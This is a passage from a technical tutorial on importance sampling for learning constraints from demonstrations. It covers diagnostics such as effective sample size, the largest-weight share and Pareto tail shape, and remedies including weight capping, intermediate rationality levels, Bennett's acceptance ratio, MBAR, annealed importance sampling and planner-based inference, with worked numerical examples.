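| 100 | 61 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.7 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 7.5 | 30% |
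| 10,000 | 69 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 8.0 | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 74 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 42 | 12% |

With 100 trajectories, the true value is 48 standard errors above the estimate. About 97% of the demonstrator's trajectories contain more than 61 direct choices, and trajectories like these have the large weights. The batch of 100 contains none of them, so both the mean and the spread of its weights are too small. The estimated standard error is larger with a million trajectories than with 1,000, although the estimate is much more accurate.

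Self-normalised estimates can fail more completely. Suppose the observer uses the batch of 1,000 to estimate how often the demonstrator makes at most 65 direct choices. The true figure is 16%, but every sampled trajectory meets this condition, so the estimate is 100% and its estimated standard error is exactly zero.

Theorem 2.1 in Chatterjee and Diaconis's paper shows that the problem is general. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size of at most ε^(−2) × 2^(1+ε^(−3)) at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same sample size works for every target, every proposal and every f whose root mean square under the target is at most 1. But the number of samples that importance sampling needs has no upper limit across these cases, so a test that nearly always passes by a fixed sample size can't be measuring convergence.

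The proof relies on exact weights averaging 1 under the proposal. Because of this, the weights can't have much probability in all of the ranges 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, so at least one range contains few weights. If n is chosen to suit that range, the batch probably has no weight above ε²n, which keeps the estimated variance small. The theorem shows that the test is unsound in principle, but its bound on n, about 2 × 10^303 for ε = 0.1, is too large to predict when the test will mislead.

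Missing trajectories make the estimate of Zd,c too low. The candidate constraint with the smallest estimate ranks first, so a candidate can rank first because the sampler covered it badly.

An observer with exact weights, such as the action-ratio weights, can detect a failed correction when the mean weight is far below 1. Return-only weights don't allow this check, so the observer has to look at their relative sizes.

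### Effective sample size

The most common check uses the formula

ESS = (Σ v(ξᵢ))² / Σ v(ξᵢ)².

The ESS is n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single trajectory has all the weight. It equals n divided by the batch's own estimate of ρ. There is no universal threshold, but the estimated relative error of the mean weight is √(1/ESS − 1/n), so an error of 10% requires an ESS of about 100. This check is more informative than the standard error alone. For the batch of 100 in the table, it gives a relative error of 51%, which is a clear warning even though the estimate is still far too low.

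Sanz-Alonso and Wang describe a small ESS as a sign that the observer may need a larger sample, but the ESS doesn't show how much larger. Because the ESS is never below 1, the batch's estimate of ρ can't exceed n. For the batch of 1,000, the estimate is 134, but the true value is about 2.8 million.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, derive the effective sample size (ESS) formula from its original definition, the number of draws from the target that would estimate the mean of a function f with the same variance as the weighted sample. Several approximations in the derivation remove f, so the formula gives the same ESS whatever an observer estimates from the batch. Their example estimates the probability of a rare event under a normal distribution, with the target as its own proposal. All the weights are equal and the ESS is n, yet the relative error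 grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Simple counting at the demonstrator's level has the same flaw, since 1,000 trajectories have an ESS of 1,000 even if none obeys the constraint.

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) calls a low effective sample size (ESS) a symptom of malfunction and warns that a high one doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But a low ESS doesn't always indicate a malfunction. When Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a normal distribution using a wider proposal, the ESS formula sometimes gave too low a value, because sampling from the proposal estimated that mean better than sampling from the target itself.

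*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) places the formula in a family with two other measures. One is the perplexity, exp(−Σ w̄ log w̄), where w̄ is a trajectory's share of the total weight. Subtracting its logarithm from log n gives an estimate of the KL divergence. The other is 1 divided by the largest share. None of the three uses the samples' locations, so none can detect an unexplored region.

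### The largest weight's share

Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend a check based on the largest share,

Qₙ = max v(ξᵢ) / Σ v(ξᵢ).

Let Qₙ be the largest share of the total weight held by any one sample in a batch of size n, and let qₙ be the average of Qₙ over many such batches. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest accepting the sample size when qₙ falls below a threshold such as 0.01. The effective sample size (ESS) is always at least 1/Qₙ, so a batch with Qₙ below 0.01 has an ESS above 100.

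The idea is that when n is too small, a few trajectories in a batch have much larger weights than the rest and supply most of the total, so Qₙ stays well above zero. When n is large enough, many trajectories contribute substantially to the total. For Boltzmann agents on large problems, their Theorem 3.5 proves that qₙ shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem if n is above the required sample size, but not if it is below. The theorem assumes that the mean return has no sudden jump at any rationality level between the sampler's and the demonstrator's.

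In the binomial example, the largest share is at least 12% at every size in the table, so all four batches fail. The threshold is strict, since the batch of a million trajectories fails even though its estimate is only 9% too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis also tried the check on Donald Knuth's method for counting the paths that cross a 10-by-10 grid without crossing themselves. In that test, qₙ was above 0.2 with 1,000 samples, began to get small at around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000.

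A single batch gives only one noisy value of Qₙ. Chatterjee and Diaconis averaged 500 batches for each sample size in the binomial example and 31 for Knuth's paths, which requires many times more simulation.

They also give a counterexample. The sampler chooses uniformly among N options, while the target puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. If the number of samples n is large but much smaller than N, the sampler probably never draws the option the target favors. All the weights are then equal, Qₙ is 1/n, and the mean weight is about half what it should be.

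This can happen with a Boltzmann demonstrator. Suppose there are a million routes, one of which has a return about 1.73 higher than all the others. At βd = 8, the demonstrator takes that route half the time. A random sampler has only a 1% chance of finding it in 10,000 trajectories, and if it misses the route, both the largest share and the ESS look perfect. Near this βd, the demonstrator's behaviour switches rapidly from one kind of route to another as βd changes, a situation that Theorem 3.5 excludes.

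### The shape of the largest weights

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is by the shape parameter k of a fitted generalised Pareto distribution. The fit uses the amounts by which the M largest of the n weights exceed the next largest weight, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, rounded down. If k is positive, only moments of order below 1/k are finite, so the variance is infinite when k ≥ 0.5 and the mean is infinite when k ≥ 1.

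They consider the correction reliable if the estimate of k is below

min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7).

The threshold is 0.5 for 100 trajectories, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more. According to Stan's *loo glossary*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, this sample-size-dependent threshold replaced fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The rule assumes that the observer also smooths the largest weights, which reduces their variance but adds some bias.

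The same theory gives a minimum sample size of roughly 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for k = 0.7 and 10 billion for k = 0.9. In Vehtari's *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, a guide to the software, halving the error for a simulated variable with k near 0.7 takes about ten times as many samples, compared with four times for an ordinary average. The guide also explains that when the true variance is infinite, standard errors look too small because the variance of a finite sample is always finite.

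If the sampler is less rational than the demonstrator and returns have a maximum, the weights have an upper limit, so their true variance is finite. The fitted k is still useful when the weights in the batch come nowhere near that limit, as Vehtari and colleagues show. They drew 10,000 samples from a Student-t distribution and reweighted them to match a normal distribution, in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights had an upper limit in every case, but by 128 dimensions only a few draws had non-negligible weight. The fitted k rose above 0.7 as the correction failed.

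The check can't detect a hidden route like the one in the previous example, since nothing in the batch suggests that a larger weight exists. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they haven't seen such a case in their simulations and applications, except with very small samples.

The fit also assumes that the weights vary continuously. In the detour example with ten decisions and βs = 2, about 28% of trajectories share the highest possible weight. The largest 94 of 1,000 weights are therefore equal, and there is no tail to fit. In this case the tie is a good sign, because the batch contains many trajectories with the highest possible weight.

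### Ten weights worked by hand

Suppose βd − βs = 2 and a batch contains the ten trajectories below. The last two columns show which trajectories obey each of two candidate constraints.

| Trajectory | Return | Weight, exp(2R) | Share of total | Obeys A | Obeys B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.549 | 55.2% | no | no |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.165 | 16.6% | no | yes |
| 3 | −1.2 | 0.091 | 9.1% | yes | no |
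| 4 | −1.4 | 0.061 | 6.1% | yes | no |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.050 | 5.0% | yes | no |
| 6 | −1.7 | 0.033 | 3.4% | yes | no |
| 7 | −2.0 | 0.018 | 1.8% | no | no |
| 8 | −2.1 | 0.015 | 1.5% | yes | no |
| 9 | −2.4 | 0.008 | 0.8% | no | no |
| 10 | −2.9 | 0.003 | 0.3% | no | yes |

The weights sum to 0.993 and their squares to 0.345, so the ESS is 0.993²/0.345 ≈ 2.9. The estimated relative error of the mean weight is √(1/2.9 − 1/10), or about 50%.

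The largest share is 55%, far above the 1% threshold. No set of ten trajectories could pass this test, because the largest of ten shares is at least 10%.

For the tail shape, M is 2, so the cutoff is the third-largest weight, 0.091. Vehtari and colleagues' fitting method requires a computer, but Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in an earlier version of the paper, mention an older estimator by Hill that is easy to calculate. It is the average of the log ratios between the largest weights and the cutoff:

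k ≈ (log(0.549/0.091) + log(0.165/0.091))/2 = (1.8 + 0.6)/2 = 1.2.

Vehtari and colleagues pull estimates of k from small batches towards 0.5 by replacing k with (Mk + 5)/(M + 10), which changes 1.2 to 0.62. Both values exceed the threshold for ten trajectories, which is 1 − 1/1 = 0, so the batch fails either way.

The same estimator gives about 1.6 for the binomial batch of 1,000 and 1.0 for the batch of a million. Both values are well above the thresholds.

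### Checking each candidate separately

A batch can be adequate for one constraint and useless for another. For each candidate c, the observer should therefore calculate the ESS from the trajectories that obey it:

ESSc = (Σ v(ξᵢ))² / Σ v(ξᵢ)², summing over the trajectories that obey c.

ESSc is the effective sample size computed with f included in the weights, as Elvira and colleagues propose, where f is 1 for trajectories that obey c and 0 for the rest. The estimated relative error of Zd,c/Zs,0 is √(1/ESSc − 1/n).

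In the table of ten, candidate A has five trajectories, a total weight of 0.250 and an ESS of 4.0. Candidate B has two trajectories, a total weight of 0.168 and an ESS of 1.04. B ranks first because its total is smaller, but trajectory 2 contributes nearly all of it. If the sampler had drawn another trajectory like trajectory 2 instead of trajectory 7, B's total would have been 0.334 and A would have ranked first.

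In the detour example, the samples run out quickly as a constraint forces more detours. The expected values below are for ten decisions, βd = 8, βs = 2 and 1,000 trajectories.

| Direct routes closed | Trajectories that obey | n/ρ for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 283 |
| One | 119 | 38 |
| Two | 14 | 5.2 |
| Three | 1.7 | 0.7 |

An observer who calculated only the overall ESS of about 283 would trust all the candidates equally. For three closed routes, the true n/ρ is below 1, but the ESS formula can't return a value that low. The number of obedient trajectories is more informative here, because one or two can't support an estimate and about 18% of batches would contain none.

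The number of obedient trajectories should be checked first because this is the simplest check and limits the others. ESSc can't exceed this number, and equals it only if the weights are equal. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* gives an example with equal weights, in which the ESS is the number of samples beyond a hard cutoff. A relative error of 10% therefore requires roughly 100 obedient trajectories even when the weights are equal.

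For the tail check, the observer can treat the m trajectories that satisfy the constraint as a batch from the constrained sampler. When m = 119, the threshold is 0.52. For constraints away from the best route, all these checks apply to the trajectories that violate the constraint.

When learning a reward, the observer should recalculate the diagnostics at each gradient step.

### Comparing sampled returns with the demonstrations

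Demonstrations can reveal trajectories that the sampler missed, because they come from outside the batch and follow the distribution that the correction is meant to reproduce.

In the binomial example, a typical demonstration has about 70 direct choices, while the best of 1,000 sampled trajectories has 65. The observer can see without calculating any weights that the batch doesn't cover the demonstrator's usual behaviour. Comparing demonstrations with samples also reveals the hidden route among a million. The demonstrator takes that route half the time, so the chance that ten demonstrations all avoid it is about one in 1,000.

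For constraints, the observer should make the comparison separately for each remaining candidate. Suppose the demonstrator in the table of ten earned −0.5 while obeying both A and B. The best sampled return is −1.2 under A and −0.9 under B. One more sampled trajectory like the demonstration would add e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 to both totals, which is more than either total is now, so the observer can't trust either estimate.

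The comparison works less well for false candidates. A false candidate may allow excellent routes that the real constraint blocks. If the batch misses those routes, the candidate's Zd,c comes out too small, and the demonstrations don't reveal the gap because the demonstrator never takes them. The observer can check for this by running an optimiser under each high-ranking candidate and seeing whether it finds a much better return than the sampler did.

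### Repeating the run

The most direct test of a ranking is to simulate several new batches with different random seeds and check whether the same candidate comes first each time. If the order of two candidates keeps changing, the observer should treat them as tied. Resampling the original batch takes less computation but can't produce new trajectories, so it understates the uncertainty.

The repeated trials in Stocking and colleagues' pendulum experiment don't test this, because they varied the demonstrations but reused the same simulated trajectories.

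Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the correction worked either, because all the runs can miss the same thing. In the example with a million routes, ten batches of 10,000 samples would all miss the best route about 90% of the time, and in those cases they would agree perfectly.

Repetition is more informative when the batch size increases. In the binomial example, the mean weight rises from 0.04 to 0.91 as the batch grows. An estimate that keeps rising suggests that important trajectories are still missing from the sample.

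The other is to change the sampler's level, βs. The ratio between two candidates' values of Zd,c doesn't depend on βs, so if their ranking changes with βs, there is a sampling problem. In the example with a million routes, a sampler at βs = 6 takes the best route about 3% of the time, so a batch of 10,000 samples would contain it around 300 times. The observer would then see that the random sampler had missed it.

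## Reducing the variance when one correction step is too large

Sometimes the weights stay too uneven even at the best single βs, and the diagnostics keep failing as the batch grows. Sanz-Alonso points out that the observer can then draw more trajectories or bring the target and proposal closer by tempering, which means passing through intermediate distributions. In reward learning, retraining the sampler already brings the two somewhat closer. The remaining remedies range from adjusting the existing weights, which requires no new simulation, to training a separate sampler for each candidate constraint. If the demonstrator almost never errs, a planner can replace sampling.

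### Truncating and smoothing the weights

The simplest remedy is to cap each weight w at a limit M. For exact weights, which average 1, the mean squared weight is then at most M. Capping also introduces a downward bias, which is at most the demonstrator's probability of following a trajectory with a weight above M.

In the binomial example of 100 decisions, suppose the observer caps the weights at 111,000, the weight of a trajectory with 74 direct choices. The mean squared weight falls from 2.8 million to about 17,000, while the expected mean weight falls from 1 to 0.87. For a million trajectories, the root-mean-square error drops from 167% to 18%.

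Most of this improvement comes from rare batches in which one huge weight would have made the estimate far too high. Capping doesn't help with the more common failure, in which the large weights are missing. The batch of 1,000 trajectories in that example has no weights near the cap, so its mean weight stays far too low.

Capping can also misrank constraints, because the largest weights belong to the best routes, and those routes determine the ranking. In the earlier example, one route with a return of −1 avoids A, and twenty routes with a return of −2 avoid B. The correct weights favour a closure at B by 149 to 1. If the observer caps every weight at the value for a return of −2, the better route loses its advantage and a closure at A wrongly ranks first by 2.7 to 1, the same answer the sampler gives without any correction.

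The smoothing method of Vehtari and colleagues replaces the largest weights with the values expected under a Pareto distribution fitted to the tail. It adapts to the batch and usually adds less bias than a fixed cap, but neither method can supply missing trajectories.

Block and Shetty keep the weights unchanged but average them differently. They split the batch into groups, take the mean weight of each group, and use the median of these means. A single extreme weight then affects only one group's mean. However, each group has to be large enough to give a reasonable estimate by itself. If the groups are too small, most of their means are too low, and so is the median.

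### Intermediate rationality levels

A better remedy is to replace one large correction with several small ones. Choose levels β₀ = βs, β₁, …, β_K = βd and write

Zd,c/Zs,c = (Z₁,c/Z₀,c) × (Z₂,c/Z₁,c) × … × (Z_K,c/Z_{K−1},c).

By Theorem 2 of Stocking and colleagues, each factor is the mean of exp((βₖ₊₁ − βₖ)R) over trajectories from the constrained sampler at level βₖ. The observer simulates a batch at every level except the last and multiplies the batch means. With n trajectories per batch, the squared relative error of the product is roughly the sum of (ρₖ − 1)/n, where ρₖ is the relative second moment for step k. A single correction would effectively multiply the ρₖ together instead of adding these per-step errors.

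The target stays the same and the estimate stays unbiased, but the observer can no longer use one unconstrained batch for all candidates. Simulating without the constraint and discarding violations works at a low level, but would leave almost no samples at higher levels. The observer therefore needs samplers that obey c, and usually has to shortlist candidates first.

In the detour example with 200 decisions and one direct route closed, 199 decisions are free. Correcting them from level 2 to level 8 in one step gives ρ ≈ 8 × 10^10. The table shows two ways of dividing this correction into six steps.

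| Step | Levels, evenly spaced | ρ | Levels, spaced by the return's spread | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 13,800 | 2 to 2.37 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | 44 | 2.37 to 2.81 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 4.2 | 2.81 to 3.35 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5 to 6 | 1.7 | 3.35 to 4.07 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 6 to 7 | 1.2 | 4.07 to 5.20 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 7 to 8 | 1.1 | 5.20 to 8 | 2.6 |
| Sum | | about 14,000 | | about 37 |

With evenly spaced steps, nearly all of the error comes from the first step, because returns vary most at low rationality. For a small step, log ρ is about (step size × standard deviation of the return)². However the steps are spaced, the products in parentheses add up to close to the integral of the standard deviation from βs to βd. Because their total is nearly fixed, the sum of their squares is smallest when the products are equal, so steps should be shorter where returns vary more.

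*Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2024) proves this rule for small steps and calls the integral the global barrier, Λ. In the detour example, Λ is the increase in 2√(T−1) arctan(e^(β/2)) from βs to βd, which is about 9.4. The last column isn't constant because each of the six steps is still large and the spread of returns falls during it.

An observer who doesn't know the spread in advance can measure it from each batch. If the batch at level βₖ has standard deviation s, a step of about 1/s keeps ρ to at most about 2.7, as long as the spread falls as β rises. Syed and colleagues instead run the whole sequence repeatedly, using each run to improve the spacing for the next.

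In the quadratic model, the standard deviation of the return is proportional to 1/β, so each level of β should be a fixed multiple of the one before. With 300 torque decisions and a demonstrator ten times as rational as the sampler, a single correction has ρ ≈ 10^108. Using 25 levels, each 1.096 times the last, reduces this to ρ ≈ 3.2 per step. A total of about 138,000 trajectories would keep the relative error to 10%.

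Spacing matters less when there are many levels. In the detour example, the squared relative error approaches 142/N for even spacing and 89/N for the best spacing, where N is the total number of trajectories.

These savings should be measured against the best single sampler. For one closed direct route and T = 200, the six well-spaced batches need about 18,000 trajectories for a relative error of 10%, and a small unconstrained batch at level 2 gives Zs,c/Zs,0. A single unconstrained sampler at the best level, 5.2, needs about 48,000 trajectories, but these can also be used for other candidates, so the extra levels are hardly worth adding.

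For a constraint that closes five direct routes, correcting from the best single level takes about 10^12 trajectories. One in 32 trajectories from a random sampler satisfies that constraint, and starting there and correcting through about 20 levels from 0 to 8 takes fewer than 100,000. Intermediate levels are therefore most useful for constraints that force several departures from the usual route.

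### Using samples from both ends of each step

In the scheme so far, each factor uses only trajectories from the lower of its two levels. If batches exist at both levels, the observer can use both. Let a be the lower level and b the upper one, let v = exp((βb − βa)R), and let r be the unknown ratio Zb/Za. With equal batch sizes, Bennett's acceptance ratio is the value of r that solves

mean of v/(r + v) over the lower batch = mean of r/(r + v) over the upper batch.

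By Bayes' rule, v/(r + v) is the probability that a trajectory with that return came from the upper level. At the solution, trajectories from either batch are equally easy to mistake for ones from the other. *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants* (Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski, 2023) describes this kind of estimate as a classification task and shows that, for a given set of levels, it has the lowest error in the paper's family of estimators.

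The gain can be large when the levels are far apart. In the first evenly spaced step of the detour example, from 2 to 3, the one-sided estimate needs about 1.4 million trajectories for a relative error of 10%, while the two-sided estimate needs about 2,000 from each level. Going from 2 to 8 in a single step is still impractical, because the two-sided estimate would need about 450 million trajectories from each level. The advantage disappears as the number of levels grows, so Chehab and colleagues recommend the one-sided estimate in that case because it is simpler.

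The last step requires trajectories from the demonstrator model under the candidate constraint c at level βd. The observer has to simulate these for each candidate, because the demonstrations follow this distribution only if c is the true constraint, which is what the observer is trying to infer.

The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, which Shirts and Chodera (2008) introduced in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, extends the method to any number of levels. *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* (2020) gives its equations, which for Boltzmann agents are

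Zᵢ = Σ [exp(βᵢR(ξ)) / Σₖ (nₖ/Zₖ) exp(βₖR(ξ))].

The outer sum covers the pooled trajectories from all levels, and nₖ is the number drawn at level k. The unknown Z values appear on both sides, so the observer starts from a guess and updates it until it stops changing. Only the ratios between Z values matter, so the observer can set one of them to 1. The observer can also estimate Z for a level with no samples of its own.

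*Reweighting from the mixture distribution* (Shirts, 2017) explains the formula more simply. The pooled trajectories are draws from a mixture of all the levels, and the denominator is the probability of a trajectory under that mixture, apart from the unknown constants. The pooled weights in guided cost learning use the same idea, but here the equations also supply the missing partition functions.

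With large samples, this estimate has the lowest variance of any known method for combining such batches, provided each batch represents its level well. Li, Van Koten and colleagues (2022) find in *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis* that slow-moving simulations at individual levels contribute considerably to the total error. An observer who generates trajectories by repeatedly modifying earlier ones should therefore count far fewer independent samples than there are trajectories in the batch.

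### Annealed importance sampling

Training a policy at every level takes a lot of computation. *Annealed Importance Sampling* (Neal, 1998) avoids this by taking each trajectory through all the levels and modifying it along the way. For a deterministic task, one run works as follows.

1. Draw a trajectory ξ from the constrained sampler at βs and set its log weight to 0.
2. Add (βₖ₊₁ − βₖ)R(ξ) to the log weight.
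3. Modify ξ using random moves that preserve the constrained Boltzmann distribution at βₖ₊₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches βd.

In the detour example, a move might pick one decision at random and propose to switch it. The run rejects the switch if it breaks c. Otherwise, the run accepts the switch if it removes a detour, and accepts it with probability e^(−β) if it adds one. This is the Metropolis rule, a standard way to build moves that preserve a given distribution.

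The mean of the final weights estimates Zd,c/Zs,c. With a single intermediate level, β₁, reweighting the starting trajectories by exp((β₁ − βs)R) makes them follow the distribution at β₁, with a mean weight of Z₁,c/Zs,c. The moves preserve that distribution, so reweighting the modified trajectories by exp((βd − β₁)R) contributes the remaining factor, Zd,c/Z₁,c. Neal proves the general case by treating the whole run as one sample. The modified trajectories don't have to be independent of the starting ones, so the estimate is unbiased even with only a few moves per level.

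However, the weights multiply along each run, so a few levels aren't enough. With the six well-spaced levels in the table, and moves that produce a fresh trajectory each time, the final weights have ρ ≈ 34,000. Neal shows that the best number of levels is roughly the number that reduces the variance of the log weights to 1. Here that is about 89 levels, which gives ρ ≈ 2.7. A relative error of 10% then takes about 170 runs, or 15,000 visits to levels in total.

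Resampling between levels reduces the variance further. The observer copies trajectories with large weights, drops those with small weights, and resets all weights to 1. In Syed and colleagues' idealised model, resampling at every level makes the errors nearly add instead of multiplying. But resampling also makes the runs dependent on each other, and the model leaves out the noise that resampling introduces.

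Neal tested the method on a six-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, starting from a normal distribution ten times as wide. With 200 levels, 1,000 runs gave estimates about as precise as 472 equally weighted samples would. Halving the number of moves at each level raised the variance of the normalised weights from 1.12 to 2.18, while halving the number of levels raised it to 2.72. For the same amount of computing, many levels with a few moves each worked better than fewer levels with more moves.

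### When annealing helps

Chehab and colleagues prove that the error of a single step can grow exponentially with the squared distance between the levels, while with many levels the error grows at most in proportion to it. Their bounds depend on the smallest and largest variance of the return between the two levels. For a nearly optimal demonstrator, the smallest variance is close to 0, so the bounds are very loose. In the detour example with even spacing, the bound is about 236,000/N, while the true value is 142/N. Chehab and colleagues also assume perfect samples at every level.

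Agarwal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions*, drop the assumption of perfect samples. They study continuous problems with two separated best regions, which for a demonstrator would be two kinds of route with equal returns. Simulating directly at level β takes time that grows exponentially with β, because simulations rarely cross between the regions. Annealing through evenly spaced levels takes time that grows only as β². The result also covers regions of nearly equal quality, but the theory doesn't specify how the constants depend on the number of dimensions.

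Annealing works badly if the demonstrator's preferred region is narrow and attracts few trajectories at low levels. Neal constructed a target with two regions, the narrower of which had two-thirds of the probability. Only 27 of 1,000 annealing runs ended in the narrower region. Their larger weights compensated, so the estimates were still compatible with the true values, but the variance of the normalised weights rose to 27.6. Using two or four times as many levels made little difference, because the runs had already settled into one region by the time the other became important. With 100 runs, there would have been a 7% chance that none ended in the narrow region, which would have put the estimate many standard errors from the truth.

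Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, found such a failure in a two-dimensional test with four separated regions. Annealed importance sampling estimated the partition function at 20% of its true value. The standard deviation between repeated estimates was only 0.08% of the true value, so repeating the run would have made the wrong estimate look precise. They started from a distribution concentrated around one point and gradually widened it, which isn't the same as raising β, but the runs still missed some regions, as Neal described.

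The same problem would arise with the best route hidden among a million. If small modifications can't turn another route into the best one, nearly every run keeps the kind of route it started with. A policy trained separately at each level can do better, because a correct sampler at an intermediate level sometimes takes the best route.

### A separate sampler for each shortlisted constraint

Once only a few candidates remain, the observer can train a policy under each one at the demonstrator's level of optimality, βd. This takes more computation per candidate than the other sampling methods, but it can remove almost all of the variance. With deterministic dynamics, one starting state and a perfectly trained policy, the weight exp(βdR(ξ))/q(ξ) equals Zd,c for every trajectory, so one trajectory would be enough to compute Zd,c.

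These weights correct the errors in real policies but add some variance. If the log-probabilities of 200 actions have independent errors of about 0.1 each, the log weights have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and ρ is about 7.

The main danger is that a policy trained at a high rationality level may never take a good route. Mixing in trajectories from a less rational policy guards against this. If 90% of the batch comes from the trained policy and 10% from the less rational one, the observer divides by the mixture 0.9q₁ + 0.1q₂. Compared with using the trained policy alone, the mean squared weight rises by at most 11% (a factor of 1/0.9), and no weight can exceed ten times what it would be under the less rational policy alone. *Revisiting the balance heuristic for estimating normalising constants* (2019) starts annealing runs from a mixture of this kind. The estimate is still unbiased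 and its variance is no higher than that of the mixture estimate, but the extra weights take time to compute.

Two constrained samplers at level βd can also be compared without weights. The share of trajectories sampled under constraint a that also obey b estimates Zd,ab/Zd,a, where Zd,ab covers trajectories that obey both. The share of trajectories sampled under b that also obey a estimates Zd,ab/Zd,b. Dividing the second share by the first estimates Zd,a/Zd,b.

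In the bridge and tunnel example at βd = 8, a quarter of the trajectories sampled with the tunnel closed also avoid the bridge, but only 0.33% of those sampled with the bridge closed also avoid the tunnel. The ratio of these fractions is 75, which matches the exact odds in favour of a tunnel closure. A batch of 10,000 trajectories sampled with the bridge closed would contain about 33 that also avoid the tunnel, which gives a relative error of about 17%. The comparison fails if trajectories that obey both constraints are too rare in either batch.

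### Replacing sampling with planning

As βd grows, the best trajectories that obey c dominate Zd,c. If R*c is the best return possible under c and m is the number of trajectories that obey it, then

βd R*c ≤ log Zd,c ≤ βd R*c + log m.

If the demonstrator is a nearly perfect optimiser, the observer can run a planner under each candidate constraint and choose the one with the smallest optimal return, R*c. The demonstration's return is the same for every candidate, so the demonstration is closest to optimal under the chosen constraint. This method doesn't require samples, weights or an exact value of βd.

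Planning does not account for how many good alternatives each candidate leaves. In the bridge and tunnel example, the best returns are −1 and −2, so comparing them gives odds of e^8 ≈ 2,981 to 1 for the tunnel. The correct odds are 75 to 1, because 40 routes share the return of −2. The planner still ranks the candidates correctly because the difference of 8 in βdR*c exceeds log 40 ≈ 3.7, but it would rank them wrongly for a demonstrator below level 3.4. A planner stuck at a poor local solution also underestimates R*c, which wrongly moves that candidate up the ranking.

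Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, use a demonstration's optimality to label other trajectories as unsafe. If the demonstration is optimal, every lower-cost trajectory that satisfies the known constraints must violate the unknown one. They find such trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. Starting from the demonstration, the algorithm picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance that keeps the cost below the demonstration's, and repeats. An integer program then marks each cell of a grid as safe or unsafe, requiring every cell on a demonstration to be safe and every lower-cost trajectory to contain at least one unsafe cell.

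Suppose a demonstrator makes ten decisions and takes one detour, at the fifth. The only shorter trajectory takes the direct route every time, and the demonstration shows that nine of those ten direct choices are safe. Chou and colleagues' rule therefore treats it as certain that the direct route at the fifth decision is closed. Under the Boltzmann model with βd = 8, the same demonstration favours that closure over no constraint by 2,982 to 1.

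*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a local version of the argument. It assumes only that no small change could improve a demonstration without violating a constraint. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions express this by requiring the gradient of an active constraint to balance the reward gradient wherever the reward could still increase. The method learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, uses it to generate nearby behaviour with higher reward, and trains a neural network to treat that behaviour as forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier offline methods without using any unsafe data.

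Local optimality is easier to satisfy than the global optimality that Chou and colleagues start from, but it reveals less. If a closed bridge sends a driver onto a distant road, there may be no small change to the route that improves the trip. The closure then can't be inferred from the local conditions, whereas a global search would find the better route across the bridge.

### Mistakes by the demonstrator

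Hard labels cause the integer program to infer constraints from the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator takes a forced detour at the fifth decision and an unnecessary one at the eighth. A trajectory that removes only the second detour has a higher reward, so the integer program wrongly marks the direct route at the eighth decision as closed too. With 200 decisions and βd = 8, about one demonstration in 15 contains at least one such mistake.

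The Boltzmann model is also wrong at first, favouring the extra closure as strongly as the real one. Its estimate improves once another demonstration takes the direct route at the eighth decision, because the model allows for the first demonstration being a rare mistake. With both demonstrations, the integer program would have no solution, because it would have to mark the same choice both safe and unsafe.

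Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrations by assuming that a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the optimum, so only trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ are certainly unsafe. In this example the demonstration costs 2 and the optimum is 1. With δ = 1, only the trajectory with no detours is certainly unsafe, so at least one of the two direct routes is closed, but the program can't determine which. Without the tolerance, its conclusion would be false. However, a Boltzmann demonstrator has no maximum error, so any fixed δ will sometimes be too small.

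Zhang and colleagues penalise departures from the optimality conditions instead of forbidding them, so an imperfect demonstration doesn't make training impossible. But the penalties aren't probabilities, so the observer still needs a demonstrator model and a reasonable estimate of βd to work out how likely a constraint is.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
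| A few extreme weights make a gradient erratic | Cap or smooth the weights | Bias towards the sampler's behaviour |
| Repeated estimates of Z occasionally come out far too high | Take the median of group means | Each group must be large enough by itself |
| The effective sample size is small even at the best βs | Add intermediate levels, closest together where returns vary most | A constrained sampler at each level |
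| One step between levels still has a large ρ | Use Bennett's acceptance ratio or add a level there | Samples from both levels |
| Batches exist at several levels and none suits every candidate | Combine them with the multistate estimate | Correlated samples increase the error |
| Training a policy at each level is too expensive | Use annealed importance sampling | Many levels and suitable random moves |
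| Annealed runs end on different kinds of route with very different weights | Change the starting sampler or the moves; more levels rarely help | Some knowledge of where the good routes are |
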